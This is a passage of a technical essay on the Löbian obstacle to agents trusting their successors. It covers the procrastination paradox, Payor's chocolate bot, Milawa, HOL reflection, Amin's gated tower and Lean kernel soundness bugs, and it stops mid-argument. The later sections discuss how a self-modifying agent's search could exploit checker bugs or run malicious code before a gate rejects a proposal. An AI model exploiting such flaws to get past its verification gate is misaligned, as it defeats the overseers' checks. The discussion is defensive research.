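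From outside the system, we can conclude that a proof of safety for κ steps guarantees safety forever, because T_κ is true for every value of κ and the proof therefore holds for any number of steps. The agents cannot draw this conclusion themselves. An agent cannot rule out that κ is 7 and that some later successor's theory will be inconsistent once those 7 steps are over. It still approves its successor because the approval criterion covers only κ steps.

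This method can handle a task with a deadline. If the agents have to set the registers by step 100, we can count it as unsafe to reach step 100 with the registers unset. A task that they may finish at any time, however late, doesn't fit this form.

One attempt let κ stand for an infinite ordinal, which would have allowed agents to prove that the succession never ends. Its author withdrew the result after finding an error. The argument needs κ−1, but some ordinals, such as ω, have no ordinal immediately before them. Fallenstein's original idea doesn't have this problem and was later used in a theorem prover.

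### Which requirements they meet

Both constructions allow endless successors. With T_κ, every successor is as strong as the first agent. In Herreshoff's chain, each agent can prove its successor's theory consistent, but the successor can prove slightly fewer theorems. Every theory in the chain still includes PA+n for every n, so no agent becomes weaker than all those theories combined.

Weaver's argument shows that no consistent theory of this kind can meet the requirement of coherent general beliefs, but each construction meets a substitute for it. If T−0 proves that every instance of a statement is provable in T−1, then T−0 also proves the general statement. If T_κ proves that every instance is provable in T_κ, then T_κ also proves the general statement with κ−1 in place of κ, provided that κ > 0.

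Reflective trust works in a similar way. An agent with T−0 can act on a sentence if it knows that PA or T−1 proves it, so it can use Parikh's sentence for PA without writing out the enormous proof. It cannot do the same for proofs in T−0 itself. An agent with T_κ that proves "I could prove this action safe for κ steps" can conclude only that the action is safe for κ−1 steps, but its test requires κ.

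Neither construction lets an agent always trust an outside copy of itself as much as a successor. An agent using T−0 trusts one that uses T−1, but two agents that both use T−0 cannot rely on each other's conclusions. An agent using T_κ can trust a copy that starts one step later as if it were a successor, but it can trust a copy that acts at the same moment for only κ−1 steps. It is odd for an agent to trust something it built more than it trusts an exact duplicate, and I think this is the clearest sign that these constructions are workarounds.

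### Weaver's assertibility logic

Weaver, in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers both 2013 constructions clever but somewhat artificial, and suspects that any solution to the problem in its current form will also be somewhat artificial. He instead changes what permits an agent to act. He adds a predicate to arithmetic, written here as J, where J(φ) means that φ is assertible, or that some argument fully justifies φ. He includes the principle φ → J(φ), called capture, but leaves out the reverse, J(φ) → φ, called release. Adopting release would mean accepting that every justification is sound, including those that use release, which he regards as circular.

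He also gives up the law of excluded middle, that every sentence is either true or false, for sentences that contain J. A sentence L equivalent to ¬J(L) shows why. L implies ¬J(L), but by capture it also implies J(L), so the system proves ¬L. If the system had release, J(L) would imply L, so ¬L would give ¬J(L), which is equivalent to L, and the system would be inconsistent. If it had excluded middle instead, either J(L) or ¬J(L) would hold. Capture gives J(¬L) from ¬L, so if J(L) held, a contradiction would be assertible, which is J(⊥). If ¬J(L) held, L would follow and contradict ¬L, which also gives J(⊥). The system would therefore prove J(⊥).

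Without these two principles, a theory can prove surprisingly strong statements about itself. Weaver adds an axiom saying that all the main axioms are assertible. The theory can then show, by induction on the lines of a proof, that everything it proves is assertible, which gives □φ → J(φ) for every φ. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem does not apply, because the theory has no general way to get from J(φ) to φ.

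The agent then follows the rule that if φ permits an action, J(φ) permits it too. The rule covers long proofs and reports from an assistant, since □φ implies J(φ). If the agent proves that every instance of φ(n) is provable, it can infer J(∀n φ(n)) and act on that. Freer's example, φ ∨ □φ, also implies J(φ). The rule is reasonable only if the original arithmetic is sound. If it is, no false arithmetical sentence is provably assertible, even under several nested J's. But if the original arithmetic is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, the theory proves J(0 = 1), so the agent could act on a falsehood. The agent never proves that acting on J(φ) is safe, so its designers have to decide that when they write the rule.

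For the harder problem of approving successors, Weaver introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, with κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1 for every i. The i-th agent acts if it proves that its action leads to the goal G with κᵢ copies of J in front. When the second agent acts, the first can infer that G with κ₂ copies of J in front is assertible. This adds one more J, giving the κ₁ copies that the first agent's test requires.

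No ordinary numbers satisfy all these equations, because κ₁ would have to be larger than every finite number. But any one proof uses only finitely many of the equations, and a large enough κ₁ satisfies those, so the equations cause no contradiction. All the agents use the same theory, and their tests differ only in the value of κᵢ. Weaver assumes without proof that the results about the simpler theory carry over to this one.

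### Willard's self-verifying arithmetics

The logician Dan Willard took the opposite approach and weakened arithmetic until the second incompleteness theorem no longer applied. Some of his theories prove their own consistency in the ordinary sense, with no extra predicate. They treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers and cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. PA's proof of internal necessitation needs a number large enough to code the longer proof that certifies a given proof, and Willard's theories do not guarantee that such a number exists.

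A theory of this type that does prove that any two numbers have a sum can verify its own consistency only for proofs in a restricted format, which does not allow proving a lemma and then applying it by modus ponens. An agent with such a theory could rule out a contradiction in its successor's theory, but it would have difficulty proving things about most programs the successor might run. It could not even prove that a program finishes after multiplying two arbitrary numbers.

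### Löb-safe logics of knowledge and belief

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* also removes internal necessitation, but from logics in which □ stands for knowledge or belief. An agent in these logics can know something without knowing that it knows it. The paper keeps the principles that whatever an agent knows is true and that an agent never believes a contradiction. It also has to drop the principle that when an agent does not know something, it knows that it does not, because this and the truth of knowledge together imply internal necessitation.

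In place of these principles, it proposes that an agent that believes φ does not also believe that it doesn't know φ. An alternative version requires only that the agent not know that it doesn't know φ. A stronger principle, that agents believe all their beliefs to be knowledge, would restore internal necessitation for belief.

The repair fails for knowledge. The paper's agents must be able to reason about self-referential sentences, and its logic keeps the necessitation rule, by which agents know everything that is provable. The argument that ruled out a soundness schema for any redefined notion of provability therefore applies to knowledge too, with D now equivalent to "the agent does not know D". That argument doesn't use internal necessitation, so removing the principle doesn't help. The argument doesn't apply to belief, because beliefs can be false.

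A proof-based agent whose theory contains PA can't drop internal necessitation, because the theory proves it for the usual □.

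## The procrastination paradox

An agent that uses Herreshoff's T−0 can approve its successor for any goal, but its theory also proves a false theorem, that ZF is inconsistent. Agents with this kind of trust also fail at a very simple task, which they put off forever. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) lists Yudkowsky's note on this problem, "The Procrastination Paradox", among the results of a December workshop.

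### Why nobody presses the button

An infinite sequence of agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, wants one of its members to press a button, no matter when. Agent n acts at step n, when it can either press the button or leave the job to later agents. It reasons in a theory Tₙ, which has the soundness schema for the next agent's theory, Tₙ₊₁. Let Press(n) be the sentence "agent n presses the button", and Later(n) the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button".

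Pressing takes a little effort, so each agent first looks for a proof that it can afford to wait:

Press(n) ↔ ¬□ₙ Later(n)

Here □ₙ means provability in Tₙ. Agent n waits if Tₙ proves that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise presses it. (The formula leaves out the limit on proof length that a real agent would need. The proof below is short, so an agent with a generous limit would also find it.)

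Agent n can now prove Later(n) in Tₙ:

1. Agent n+1 either presses the button or waits.
2. If it presses, Later(n) is true.
3. If it waits, it has a proof that a later agent will press, so □ₙ₊₁ Later(n+1).
4. By the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁, Later(n+1) is true.
5. Any agent after agent n+1 is also after agent n, so Later(n) is true in this case too.

Agent n therefore waits. The same argument applies for every n, so every agent waits and no agent ever presses the button. Each Tₙ proves the false sentence Later(n), so none of the theories is sound.

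The theories Tₙ can still be consistent. For each later agent, Tₙ can prove that the agent waits, because the proof that agent finds can be checked in Tₙ. But no finite amount of checking covers all the later agents, so Tₙ never refutes the claim that one of them presses the button. PA plus □⊥ has the same property.

The argument works for any chain of theories that a program can generate, if each theory has the soundness schema for the next. The conclusion also follows from Pakhomov and Walsh's result on 2-consistency, but this argument is easier.

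If each agent considered pressing before it considered waiting, agent 0 would press at once, because pressing also achieves the goal. This change would not fix the theories, though. Tₙ still proves false sentences about the agents described above, whether or not anyone builds them, and some other task could depend on those sentences.

### A regress without a starting point

Suppose the agents could see the future instead of relying on proofs, and each pressed the button if and only if no later agent would. If agent 5 presses, then no later agent does, so agent 6 doesn't press. But no agent after 6 presses either, so agent 6 should press. Agent 5 therefore can't press, and the same reasoning applies to every other agent. But if no agent presses, the rule requires every agent to press, which is a contradiction.

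This is Yablo's paradox with agents in place of sentences. Stephen Yablo's original, published in 1993, is an infinite list of sentences, each stating that all the later ones are untrue. No sentence refers to itself or to an earlier one, so the references form no loop, yet there is no consistent way to call the sentences true or untrue.

The agents with foresight follow the rule Press(n) ↔ ¬Later(n), which is the original rule without the box. Löb's sentence likewise uses provability where Curry's uses truth. The rule without the box is contradictory, so no agents could follow it. Agents can follow the original rule, but their theories have false theorems.

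A comment under *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the agents' reasoning is an induction without a base case. The reasoning shows that the button is safe with one agent if it is safe with the next, but not that it is safe with any of them. This is a good diagnosis, though the comment also calls step 4 invalid, which isn't quite right. The step follows from the axioms of Tₙ, but those axioms can't all be true because the induction has no base case.

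When the chain of agents ends, the same reasoning is harmless. If four agents use PA+3, PA+2, PA+1 and PA in that order, the first three can each prove that a later agent will press the button, so they wait. No agent follows the fourth, and PA is sound, so the fourth finds no proof that a later agent will press. It therefore presses the button, and the first three were right that a later agent would.

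### Testing the descending theories and the κ theory

Herreshoff's chain permits endless delay, because step 4 is an instance of the soundness schema that T−n has for T−(n+1).

The missing base case comes from T−0's false theorem that some number codes a contradiction in ZF. If m were the smallest such number, T−m would be equivalent to PA, with no axiom for trusting the next theory. Agent m would then press the button unless PA proved that a later agent would. T−0 also proves that PA is sound, so it proves that some agent presses the button at step m or later in either case. The agents are therefore all waiting for one whose number codes a contradiction in ZF, and no such agent exists if ZF is consistent.

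The chain Sₙ, in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent, avoids this problem. Consistency gives Fallenstein's agents the soundness schema for Π₁ sentences, but Later(n+1) is a claim that a certain agent exists, so it isn't Π₁ and step 4 fails. We can also show directly that some agent will press. If agent 0 waits, it has a proof in S₀ that a later agent presses, and because S₀ is sound, one does.

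The κ theory also blocks the argument at step 4. Its trust axiom applies only if κ is above 0, so agent n can derive

κ > 0 → Later(n)

but its test requires Later(n) without the condition. T_κ cannot prove κ > 0, and no cleverer proof will help. Later(n) implies that some agent finds no proof that it can wait. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so Later(n) implies that T_κ is consistent, which T_κ cannot prove. Agent 0 therefore finds no proof and presses the button immediately.

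This assumes that the designers state the goal in full. The κ method normally tests whether an action is acceptable for κ steps, and there are two natural ways to state the button goal in that form. One is "somebody presses within the next κ steps". That is false when κ is 0, so T_κ never proves it, and the agents don't wait. The other is "for the next κ steps, it remains possible to press the button". Waiting always passes this test, so the agents could wait forever without relying on any false theorem.

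A later variant of the κ theory gives the agents an oracle that tells them whether κ is above a given number. The agents no longer lose a step of trust at each approval, but they can procrastinate again. The variant's author does not consider this a severe problem and would restrict the agents' goals instead.

### Safety goals and achievement goals

The restriction is to safety goals, which fail at a definite moment if they fail at all. If a history of the world violates such a goal, some finite part of that history is enough to establish the violation, whatever happens afterwards. "Never destroy the world" is a safety goal. "Press the button at some time" is an achievement goal, because even after a million steps of waiting the agents haven't failed, since the next one could still press. Computer scientists make nearly the same distinction between safety and liveness properties of programs.

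If violations of a safety goal are checkable, the claim that the goal will hold is a Π₁ sentence, and even a theory as unsound as T−0 proves such sentences only when they are true. The theory can still prove the false claim that somebody will press the button, because no single step refutes that claim.

The two kinds of goal also differ in which agents can do the work. Any agent can press the button, so each has a reason to leave it to another. But only agent 12 can keep step 12 free of harm, and it must still do so if it approves a successor. If every agent in an endless sequence keeps its own step free of harm, they achieve the whole goal.

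A safety goal can still require useful work. For example, the goal might be to output m² + 1 at every step m (1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on), except that an agent that gets stuck may output 0, after which later outputs don't matter. An agent can't postpone its number, because a missing output violates the goal at that step. James Payor's chocolate problem, a later test case for trust in successors, also has a safety goal.

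Many ordinary aims do not fit this form. A laboratory that must avoid accidents and eventually find a cure has both a safety goal and an achievement goal, and an agent that only avoids accidents could run it forever without finding anything. Another note from the 2013 workshop, by Soares, combines the sound chain with the κ theory to handle some goals that are not obviously Π₁. The combination is called "Fallenstein's monster" because it looks grafted together.

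### The same delay with probabilities

The paradox can arise without formal proof. In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, each agent instead asks a reflective oracle about the agents after it. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to output 1, even if the program itself consults the oracle.

Let Bₙ be the claim that agent n or some later agent presses the button. Agent n must press if the oracle gives Bₙ₊₁ a probability below 1, and otherwise may either press or not. Suppose the oracle gave Bₙ a probability below 1. Bₙ₊₁ can't be more likely than Bₙ, so its probability would also be below 1. Agent n would then have to press, which would make Bₙ certain and contradict the supposition. The oracle must therefore give every Bₙ a probability of 1.

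But now no agent has to press the button. If none of them does, the oracle's answers are still consistent with one another: Bₙ is certain because Bₙ₊₁ is, Bₙ₊₁ is certain because Bₙ₊₂ is, and so on forever. The oracle satisfies every equation that defines it but is wrong about the button. Paul Christiano's logic, which assigns probabilities to sentences, fails in a similar way.

### Deadlines and discounting

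A deadline turns an achievement goal into a safety goal, as it did for the registers. If somebody has to press the button by step 100, agent 100 can't leave the job to a later agent. A consistent theory also can't prove a false statement about so short a period, so agent 100 presses the button.

The other agents can still wait because each can prove that somebody will press in time. The agents then meet the deadline at the last possible step. Each step of waiting adds to the risk of a breakdown, but the agents have no reason to act sooner if their proof leaves out breakdowns.

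In *It's Rational for AI Agents to Procrastinate*, Schiavone, Cohen and McIlraith find a different reason for delay, in tasks with a deadline. In their "labour games", a group of agents must perform a costly action a certain number of times before time runs out, and each agent wants to do as little of the work as it can without endangering the task. In a group of opaque agents, each tends to put off its share. This procrastination doesn't depend on a false theorem, so sound reasoning would not prevent it.

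Choosing a deadline is also difficult because nobody knows how long it takes to find a cure. An early deadline may rule out every workable plan, and a late one permits a long delay. If each agent may extend the deadline by one step, the original paradox returns.

Discounting makes a later press worth less, without imposing a fixed cut-off. Suppose pressing at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ and never pressing is worth 0. An agent that chooses the action with the highest provable value presses immediately. Discounting works by creating deadlines. A proof that the outcome will be worth at least 0.5 is also a proof that somebody presses by step 6, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. But an agent that requires only a provable value above 0 has no deadline and can still wait forever.

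Discounting also helps with a related puzzle that doesn't involve trust. A single agent gets t units of value for pressing a button after t steps. Waiting one more step is always better, so there is no best time to press, but never pressing is worst of all. With the same discount, the value becomes t × 0.9ᵗ, which is highest at steps 9 and 10. If the reward doubled at every step, this discount would be too weak, and there would again be no best time.

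Fallenstein has suggested the more general requirement that sufficiently late actions make only a small difference to the total value. *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* says that agents with reflective oracles would then probably choose optimally, but a reply to it questions whether we should want such values. Under them, a wonderful civilisation that lasts long enough and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, for instance, a civilisation that ends after 1,000 steps has more than 99.99% of the value of an endless one. Someone who rejects that conclusion can't use discounting to avoid the paradox, at least not for goals about the long-term future.

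Another participant in the discussion finds it hard to take the paradox seriously, because many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems and real situations are finite. The usual answer is that people see at once that somebody has to press the button, so a theory that doesn't reach this conclusion fails to describe how they reason about such cases. A practical answer is that an agent can procrastinate even in a finite world if its model of the future has no end. It will wait for successors that exist only in its model, and the button will still be unpressed when the last real successor shuts down.

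## Requiring a weaker proof about the successor

Herreshoff and Fallenstein got around the Löbian obstacle by changing the theory in which the agents reason, but it is also possible to keep T and change what the agent has to prove. A1 could prove that all of A0's actions would be provably safe, but its test required a proof that they would be safe. If the test requires only provable safety in the right places, A1 no longer needs the missing step from □φ to φ.

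### The chocolate problem

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, gives a very small example. A program, or bot, has to answer whether it would like some chocolate and, when given the source code of another program, Y, whether it accepts Y as its successor. We want the bot to take the chocolate and accept a wide range of successors, but every program in any chain of successors must also take the chocolate.

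Let good(X) mean that in every finite sequence of bots that starts with X, if each bot accepts the next, then every bot in the sequence takes the chocolate. Then X is good exactly when X takes the chocolate and every successor X accepts is good.

The obvious design, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts Y if and only if T proves good(Y). If T is sound, Bot accepts only good successors, so Bot is good. But Bot won't accept an exact copy of itself. Since Bot takes the chocolate, good(Bot) is equivalent to

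for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).

Let R be a bot that refuses chocolate. T refutes good(R), so for Y = R this condition becomes □⊥ → ⊥. A proof of good(Bot) would therefore give a proof in T that T is consistent, and a consistent T has no such proof.

Payor's repair is to add a box to the definition:

good∗(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and □good∗(Y) for every Y that X accepts.

The new design, Bot∗, takes the chocolate and accepts Y if and only if T proves good∗(Y). We can now ask whether Bot∗ accepts itself.

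1. By definition, good∗(Bot∗) holds if Bot∗ takes the chocolate and □good∗(Y) is true for every Y that Bot∗ accepts.
2. Bot∗ takes the chocolate, and it accepts Y exactly when □good∗(Y).
3. So good∗(Bot∗) is equivalent to "for every Y, □good∗(Y) → □good∗(Y)".
4. This is trivially true, so T proves good∗(Bot∗), and Bot∗ accepts itself.

The copy can accept another copy in the same way, and so on indefinitely. Payor explains that Bot needs one proof, of some fixed length, that all later proofs of any length are trustworthy, while Bot∗ only has to prove that for each new successor, there will be a proof that it is good∗.

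### Why the circular definition is allowed

The definition of good∗ refers to good∗ only inside the box, where it needs only the formula's code. The diagonal lemma, with X as a variable, gives a formula that satisfies this definition. One reader of Payor's post worried that many formulas might satisfy it, so that bots built with different ones would not trust each other. The reader withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent, as it does for other modal fixed points.

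Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's sentence OK(b) was also circular, but every action satisfied it, because an action counted as OK if it was either safe or provably OK. In good∗, provability is an extra requirement rather than an alternative. Refusing the chocolate is enough to make R fail, so T refutes good∗(R), and Bot∗ accepts R only if T is inconsistent.

Payor's method would not work for the button in the procrastination paradox. The natural version of good∗(X) would require X either to press the button or to hand over to some Y with □good∗(Y). Suppose a bot W never presses the button and always hands over to a copy of itself. Then good∗(W) ↔ □good∗(W), so good∗(W) is a Henkin sentence and T proves it. W passes the test even though no bot ever presses the button. The chocolate case is different because taking the chocolate is a safety goal, and each bot has to do its own share.

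### What Bot∗ cannot prove

Bot∗ accepts itself but cannot prove that it is good in the original sense. A proof of good(Bot∗) would have to show that Bot∗ never accepts R, which again amounts to proving that T is consistent.

We can reach this conclusion from outside if we trust T. Payor assumes that T is sound, but 1-consistency is enough when the bots are ordinary programs. Suppose Bot∗ accepts X₁ and X₁ accepts X₂.

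1. T proves good∗(X₁), because Bot∗ found a proof.
2. T can verify by calculation that X₁ accepts X₂, so it proves □good∗(X₂).
3. A 1-consistent theory never proves that a proof exists when there is none. So T really does prove good∗(X₂), and therefore that X₂ takes the chocolate.
4. "X₂ takes the chocolate" says that a certain calculation finishes with the answer yes. This is again the kind of sentence that a 1-consistent theory proves only if it is true.

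The same steps cover longer chains.

If T is merely consistent, a later successor can still refuse the chocolate. Let T be PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. Then T proves □⊥, and so proves □good∗(Y) for every Y, including R. Take a bot that accepts the chocolate but also accepts R as its successor. T proves that this bot is good∗, so Bot∗ accepts it. The bot then accepts R, which refuses the chocolate. The designers therefore have to judge T for themselves before they run Bot∗.

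### Which successors Bot∗ accepts

Bot∗ accepts every successor that Bot accepts. Payor proves this using Löb's theorem. Let E be the statement that □good(X) implies □good∗(X) for every X, and suppose that T proves E. If T proves good(X), then it proves that X takes the chocolate and that every successor X accepts is provably good. By E, those successors are also provably good∗, so T proves good∗(X). This argument can be formalized in T, so T proves □E → E, and by Löb's theorem it proves E. Since good∗(Bot) is equivalent to E, Bot∗ also accepts Bot.

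However, Bot∗ refuses at least one reasonable successor. Let Z take the chocolate and accept Y when T proves □good∗(Y), so that Z is satisfied with a proof that a proof exists. This could be useful when the full proof is too long to write out, as with Parikh's sentence. If T is 1-consistent, Z accepts exactly the same bots as Bot∗. But good∗(Z) requires

for every Y, □□good∗(Y) → □good∗(Y),

and for Y = R this is □□⊥ → □⊥. If T proved that, then by Löb's theorem T would prove □⊥, which is false. Bot∗ therefore refuses a successor that would make all the same choices.

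Payor calls the method brittle for this reason. It works because the definition has an extra box at exactly the point where the successor will search for a proof, and a designer had to put it there by hand. Letting the bots use any number of boxes would probably bring difficulties of its own, as it did for Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Payor also says that the idea isn't new and credits a much earlier online post by someone called Giles. (The result known as Payor's lemma is a different one, about cooperation between programs.)

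In an older proposal, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, X instead accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. In the chocolate problem, the number of steps is the number of handovers before some bot refuses. X accepts itself immediately, since nothing can lose in fewer steps than itself. X is also safe. If it could lose, its shortest way of losing would go through some successor Y, and Y would then lose in one step fewer than X, which contradicts what PA proved. This argument also relies on PA being sound, which PA can't prove.

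### Replacing a proof checker: Milawa

A program that checks proofs can compare a replacement with itself in much the same way. It can demand a proof that the new checker is a conservative extension, meaning that whatever the new checker accepts, the old one could have proved:

□_new φ → □_old φ, for every φ.

Both sides of the condition have a box, so proving it doesn't require deriving φ from □φ. If the new checker is a copy of the old one, the condition is trivial, as it was for Bot∗.

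Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe Milawa, a theorem prover whose core program, or kernel, is 1,700 lines of Lisp. At first, the kernel accepts only proofs that spell out every step using the basic rules of Milawa's logic. Its `switch` command installs a different checker, provided that the user has already proved a "fidelity claim", which is that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a formula, there is a proof of the same formula that the original checker would accept.

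One of the first rules that Milawa gains this way is that B ∨ A follows from A ∨ B. The original checker has no such rule. It has a rule that gives ¬A ∨ A for any A, and another, called cut, that derives B ∨ C from A ∨ B and ¬A ∨ C. Taking C to be A, the full proof is:

1. A ∨ B (given)
2. ¬A ∨ A
3. B ∨ A, by cut from lines 1 and 2

Davis wrote a function that produces this longer proof for any A and B, and proved that the result is always valid and has the right conclusion. A checker can then accept the swap as a single step without running the function. As Moore emphasises in *Milawa*, the low-level proof does not have to be generated, because Davis has proved that it exists.

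Milawa goes through ten such replacements. The Level 2 checker adds 26 simple rules, and Level 11 can apply whole sequences of automatic proof methods as one step. The current checker verifies each fidelity claim, but every claim is about the original checker, so errors of principle don't build up from one level to the next. The intermediate levels were necessary because a direct fidelity proof for Level 11 would have been too large. Even the fidelity proof for Level 2, with its supporting theorems, takes up 1.7 gigabytes.

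Davis and Myreen measured the effect on one moderately difficult theorem, which they proved at each level:

| Level | Main addition | Size of proof (millions of list cells) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | abandoned after using more than 25 gigabytes | – |
| 2 | basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 6 | splitting a claim into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 9 | simple rewriting | 129 | 440 |
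| 11 | all remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

A Level 11 proof of this theorem is about 300 times smaller than a Level 2 proof. Milawa can therefore use theorems whose full proofs it could never store, which is what reflective trust requires. However, it doesn't gain any theorems in principle. A checker with a useful new axiom would fail the fidelity test, even if the axiom were true.

As with Bot∗, acting on □φ is a design decision, and it is safe only if the logic is trustworthy. If Milawa's logic proved the false statement that it was inconsistent, it would also prove that every formula has a proof. The fidelity claim would then be provable even for a checker that accepts everything, and the kernel would install that checker.

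Davis and Myreen removed this worry by working in a stronger logic. They used HOL4, a separate theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL), to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that its kernel follows the logic. They also proved the correctness of the machine code that runs the kernel, except for a small program that starts it and handles input and output. These results show that Milawa can never prove a false statement, whichever checkers a user installs. While doing the proofs, they found two minor bugs in the kernel, which many careful people had already read. Davis and Myreen acknowledge that the result still depends on HOL4, the operating system, the hardware and their own definitions.

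### Requiring soundness instead: reflection in HOL4

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, wanted a test that would let a replacement prove new things, as long as they were true. For that, HOL4 has to be able to infer φ from "φ is provable in HOL". They wrote a program that uses an extra assumption about infinite sets to produce a proof of this implication for almost any given φ.

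The assumption is that a strongly inaccessible cardinal larger than HOL's basic infinite type exists. This is an uncountable size that we can't reach from smaller sizes by forming power sets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. A collection of this size can serve as a model of set theory, and so of a copy of HOL inside HOL. Whatever the inner copy proves is true in the model. The program then proves, piece by piece, that φ has the same meaning in the model as it does outside.

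The resulting principle can't be repeated as it stands, because the proof of φ in the inner copy may use only the ordinary axioms of HOL, without the assumption about the cardinal. If the inner proof assumes n nested inaccessible cardinals, the outer proof must assume n + 1. This is the same descending hierarchy as T+n, with cardinals in place of soundness axioms.

To get around this, Fallenstein and Kumar use the idea behind the κ theory. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself, including the part that decides on replacements. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and the versions it permits behave safely for t updates, and let LCA(t) be the assumption of t nested inaccessible cardinals. (LCA(0) says only that there is enough room for HOL's basic infinite type.) The system installs v only if it has a proof of

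for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v).

Now suppose that LCA(t+1) holds and the initial system, v₀, installs v. The reflection principle uses up one cardinal and gives Safe(t, v). Counting the update from v₀ to v, v₀ is safe for t+1 updates, so LCA(t+1) implies Safe(t+1, v₀). This has the form that the test requires, except for the case t = 0, which needs a separate proof that v₀ itself behaves safely. A later version can therefore use the same argument to approve another.

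HOL's own rules stay the same, because the assumption is part of the statement the system has to prove. To conclude that the file is safe, somebody still has to believe LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this would follow from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger infinity that set theorists often study. It's strange for the safety of a file to depend on such an assumption, and the conservative test doesn't need one. Fallenstein and Kumar built the tools for proving these principles and left a working self-modifying system for later.

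### Amin's gated tower

Amin's interpreter also uses the conservative test. The design separates a proposer, which suggests a change and supplies evidence for it, from a gate, which checks the evidence. The proposer can be a person, a search program or a language model, and it doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the gate rejects the change if the evidence is bad.

The interpreter is a tower of levels. A level's rule for applying functions to arguments is stored as data at the level above, where a program can change it. An earlier generation of such systems did not restrict these changes. In Amin's tower, each boundary between levels has a gate, and the gate's own policy is data that can change with the approval of the gate above.

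The multiplication change replaces the application rule with one that multiplies if the operator is a number and otherwise calls the old rule. The old rule fails on (2 3 4), so giving this expression a value doesn't alter any earlier result. The certificate shows that on every call where the old rule succeeds, the new one returns the same value. The doubling change can't have such a certificate, because it would change the value of (+ 1 2) from 3 to 6.

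*lean-emerald*, a short version of Amin's code, shows that without the gate, both changes go through and (2 3 4) then evaluates to 48. It also includes a general theorem that after any series of approved changes, every program without side effects that worked in the original tower still gives the same value.

In another version, *lean-green*, Anthropic's model Claude acts as the proposer. The gate accepts only application rules of one fixed shape, which pass everything except numbers on to the old rule. A Lean theorem shows that rules of this shape are conservative, so the gate doesn't require a new proof each time, but the theorem covers only the first such change. For comparison, the code also includes a looser policy that checks only that the new rule starts by testing whether the operator is a number, and this policy would admit a rule that breaks addition.

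Löb's theorem doesn't block changes to the application rule. A change to the gate's policy is closer to Milawa's problem, and Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection among the open questions. In any case, Lean stays outside the tower, and nothing in the tower can replace it.

### What AI-written proofs change

Milawa and the Lisp system that runs it took about four person-years to develop and verify. Proofs like these now take much less work. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reports that a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. The translation passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. An agent that needs a fidelity proof or a conservative-extension certificate for each change could now plausibly get one from a language model.

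A better supply of proofs makes the weaker tests practical, since the proofs they require exist. It doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, because no search can find a proof in T of T's own consistency.

It also makes the checker more important. If a language model writes a proof that no person reads, all the confidence in the result comes from the program that checked it. In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two serious bugs in its kernel, the program that checks proofs. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could make the kernel accept a proof of False, and therefore of anything. The bug did not affect Lean's recommended procedure for checking possibly malicious proofs.

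Six days later, Lean's developers released a fix for another bug, found by Ramana Kumar, which did get past that procedure. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the kernel failed to check certain unused parameters in a definition. The fault was in the program, not in Lean's underlying theory. An independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

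Ordinary users would rarely run into such bugs by accident, but a self-modifying agent searches for anything that its gate will accept. If a false certificate is easier to find than a true one, a powerful enough search may find the false one first. Amin's code has a similar weak point. Before the gate examines a proposal, *lean-green* runs the Lean text that Claude wrote, so a malicious command in that text would take effect even if the gate then rejected the proposal. The *lean-green* documentation says that this stage is not a security boundary.

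One defence is to use several checkers. Lean hosts a collection of independently written kernels so that disagreements between them expose bugs. This helps, although Kumar's example shows that agreement between two checkers isn't conclusive. Another defence is to verify the checker. Carneiro (2025) is doing this in *Lean4Lean* for a Lean checker written in Lean, and the work has already uncovered one soundness bug. If Lean's theory is consistent, Lean can't prove that it is, but it can prove that a checker follows the theory's rules, much as in Milawa's fidelity claims.

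People also still have to decide what the proof should establish. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) notes that a reader of a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needs to check only that the short formal statement matches Fermat's theorem. The conditions for Bot∗ and for Milawa's checkers are also short enough to read. The specification of a larger program can easily omit something. *Who Watches the Watchers* found that the proofs about the AI-written version of zlib covered compression and decompression but not the code that reads ZIP file headers, which used a size from an untrusted file without checking it. There was also a memory bug in the Lean runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on and which all the proofs had assumed to be correct.

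## Agents that prove things about their own choices and about copies

A proof-based agent can search for proofs about its own next action as well as about a successor's. If it acts on a proof of a statement φ, it can make φ true by doing so. □φ → φ then holds because of how the agent works, and T can prove this from the agent's code. By Löb's theorem, T then proves φ itself. This is harmful if φ describes a bad choice, but it can also let two programs cooperate.

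### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, but not both. Let A be the bill it takes and U the money it ends up with. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". When it finds one, it takes the $5 if x is larger and the $10 if y is larger. Let S be the sentence

if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0.

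Suppose the agent happens to look for a proof of S before anything else. T can then reason about the agent's code as follows:

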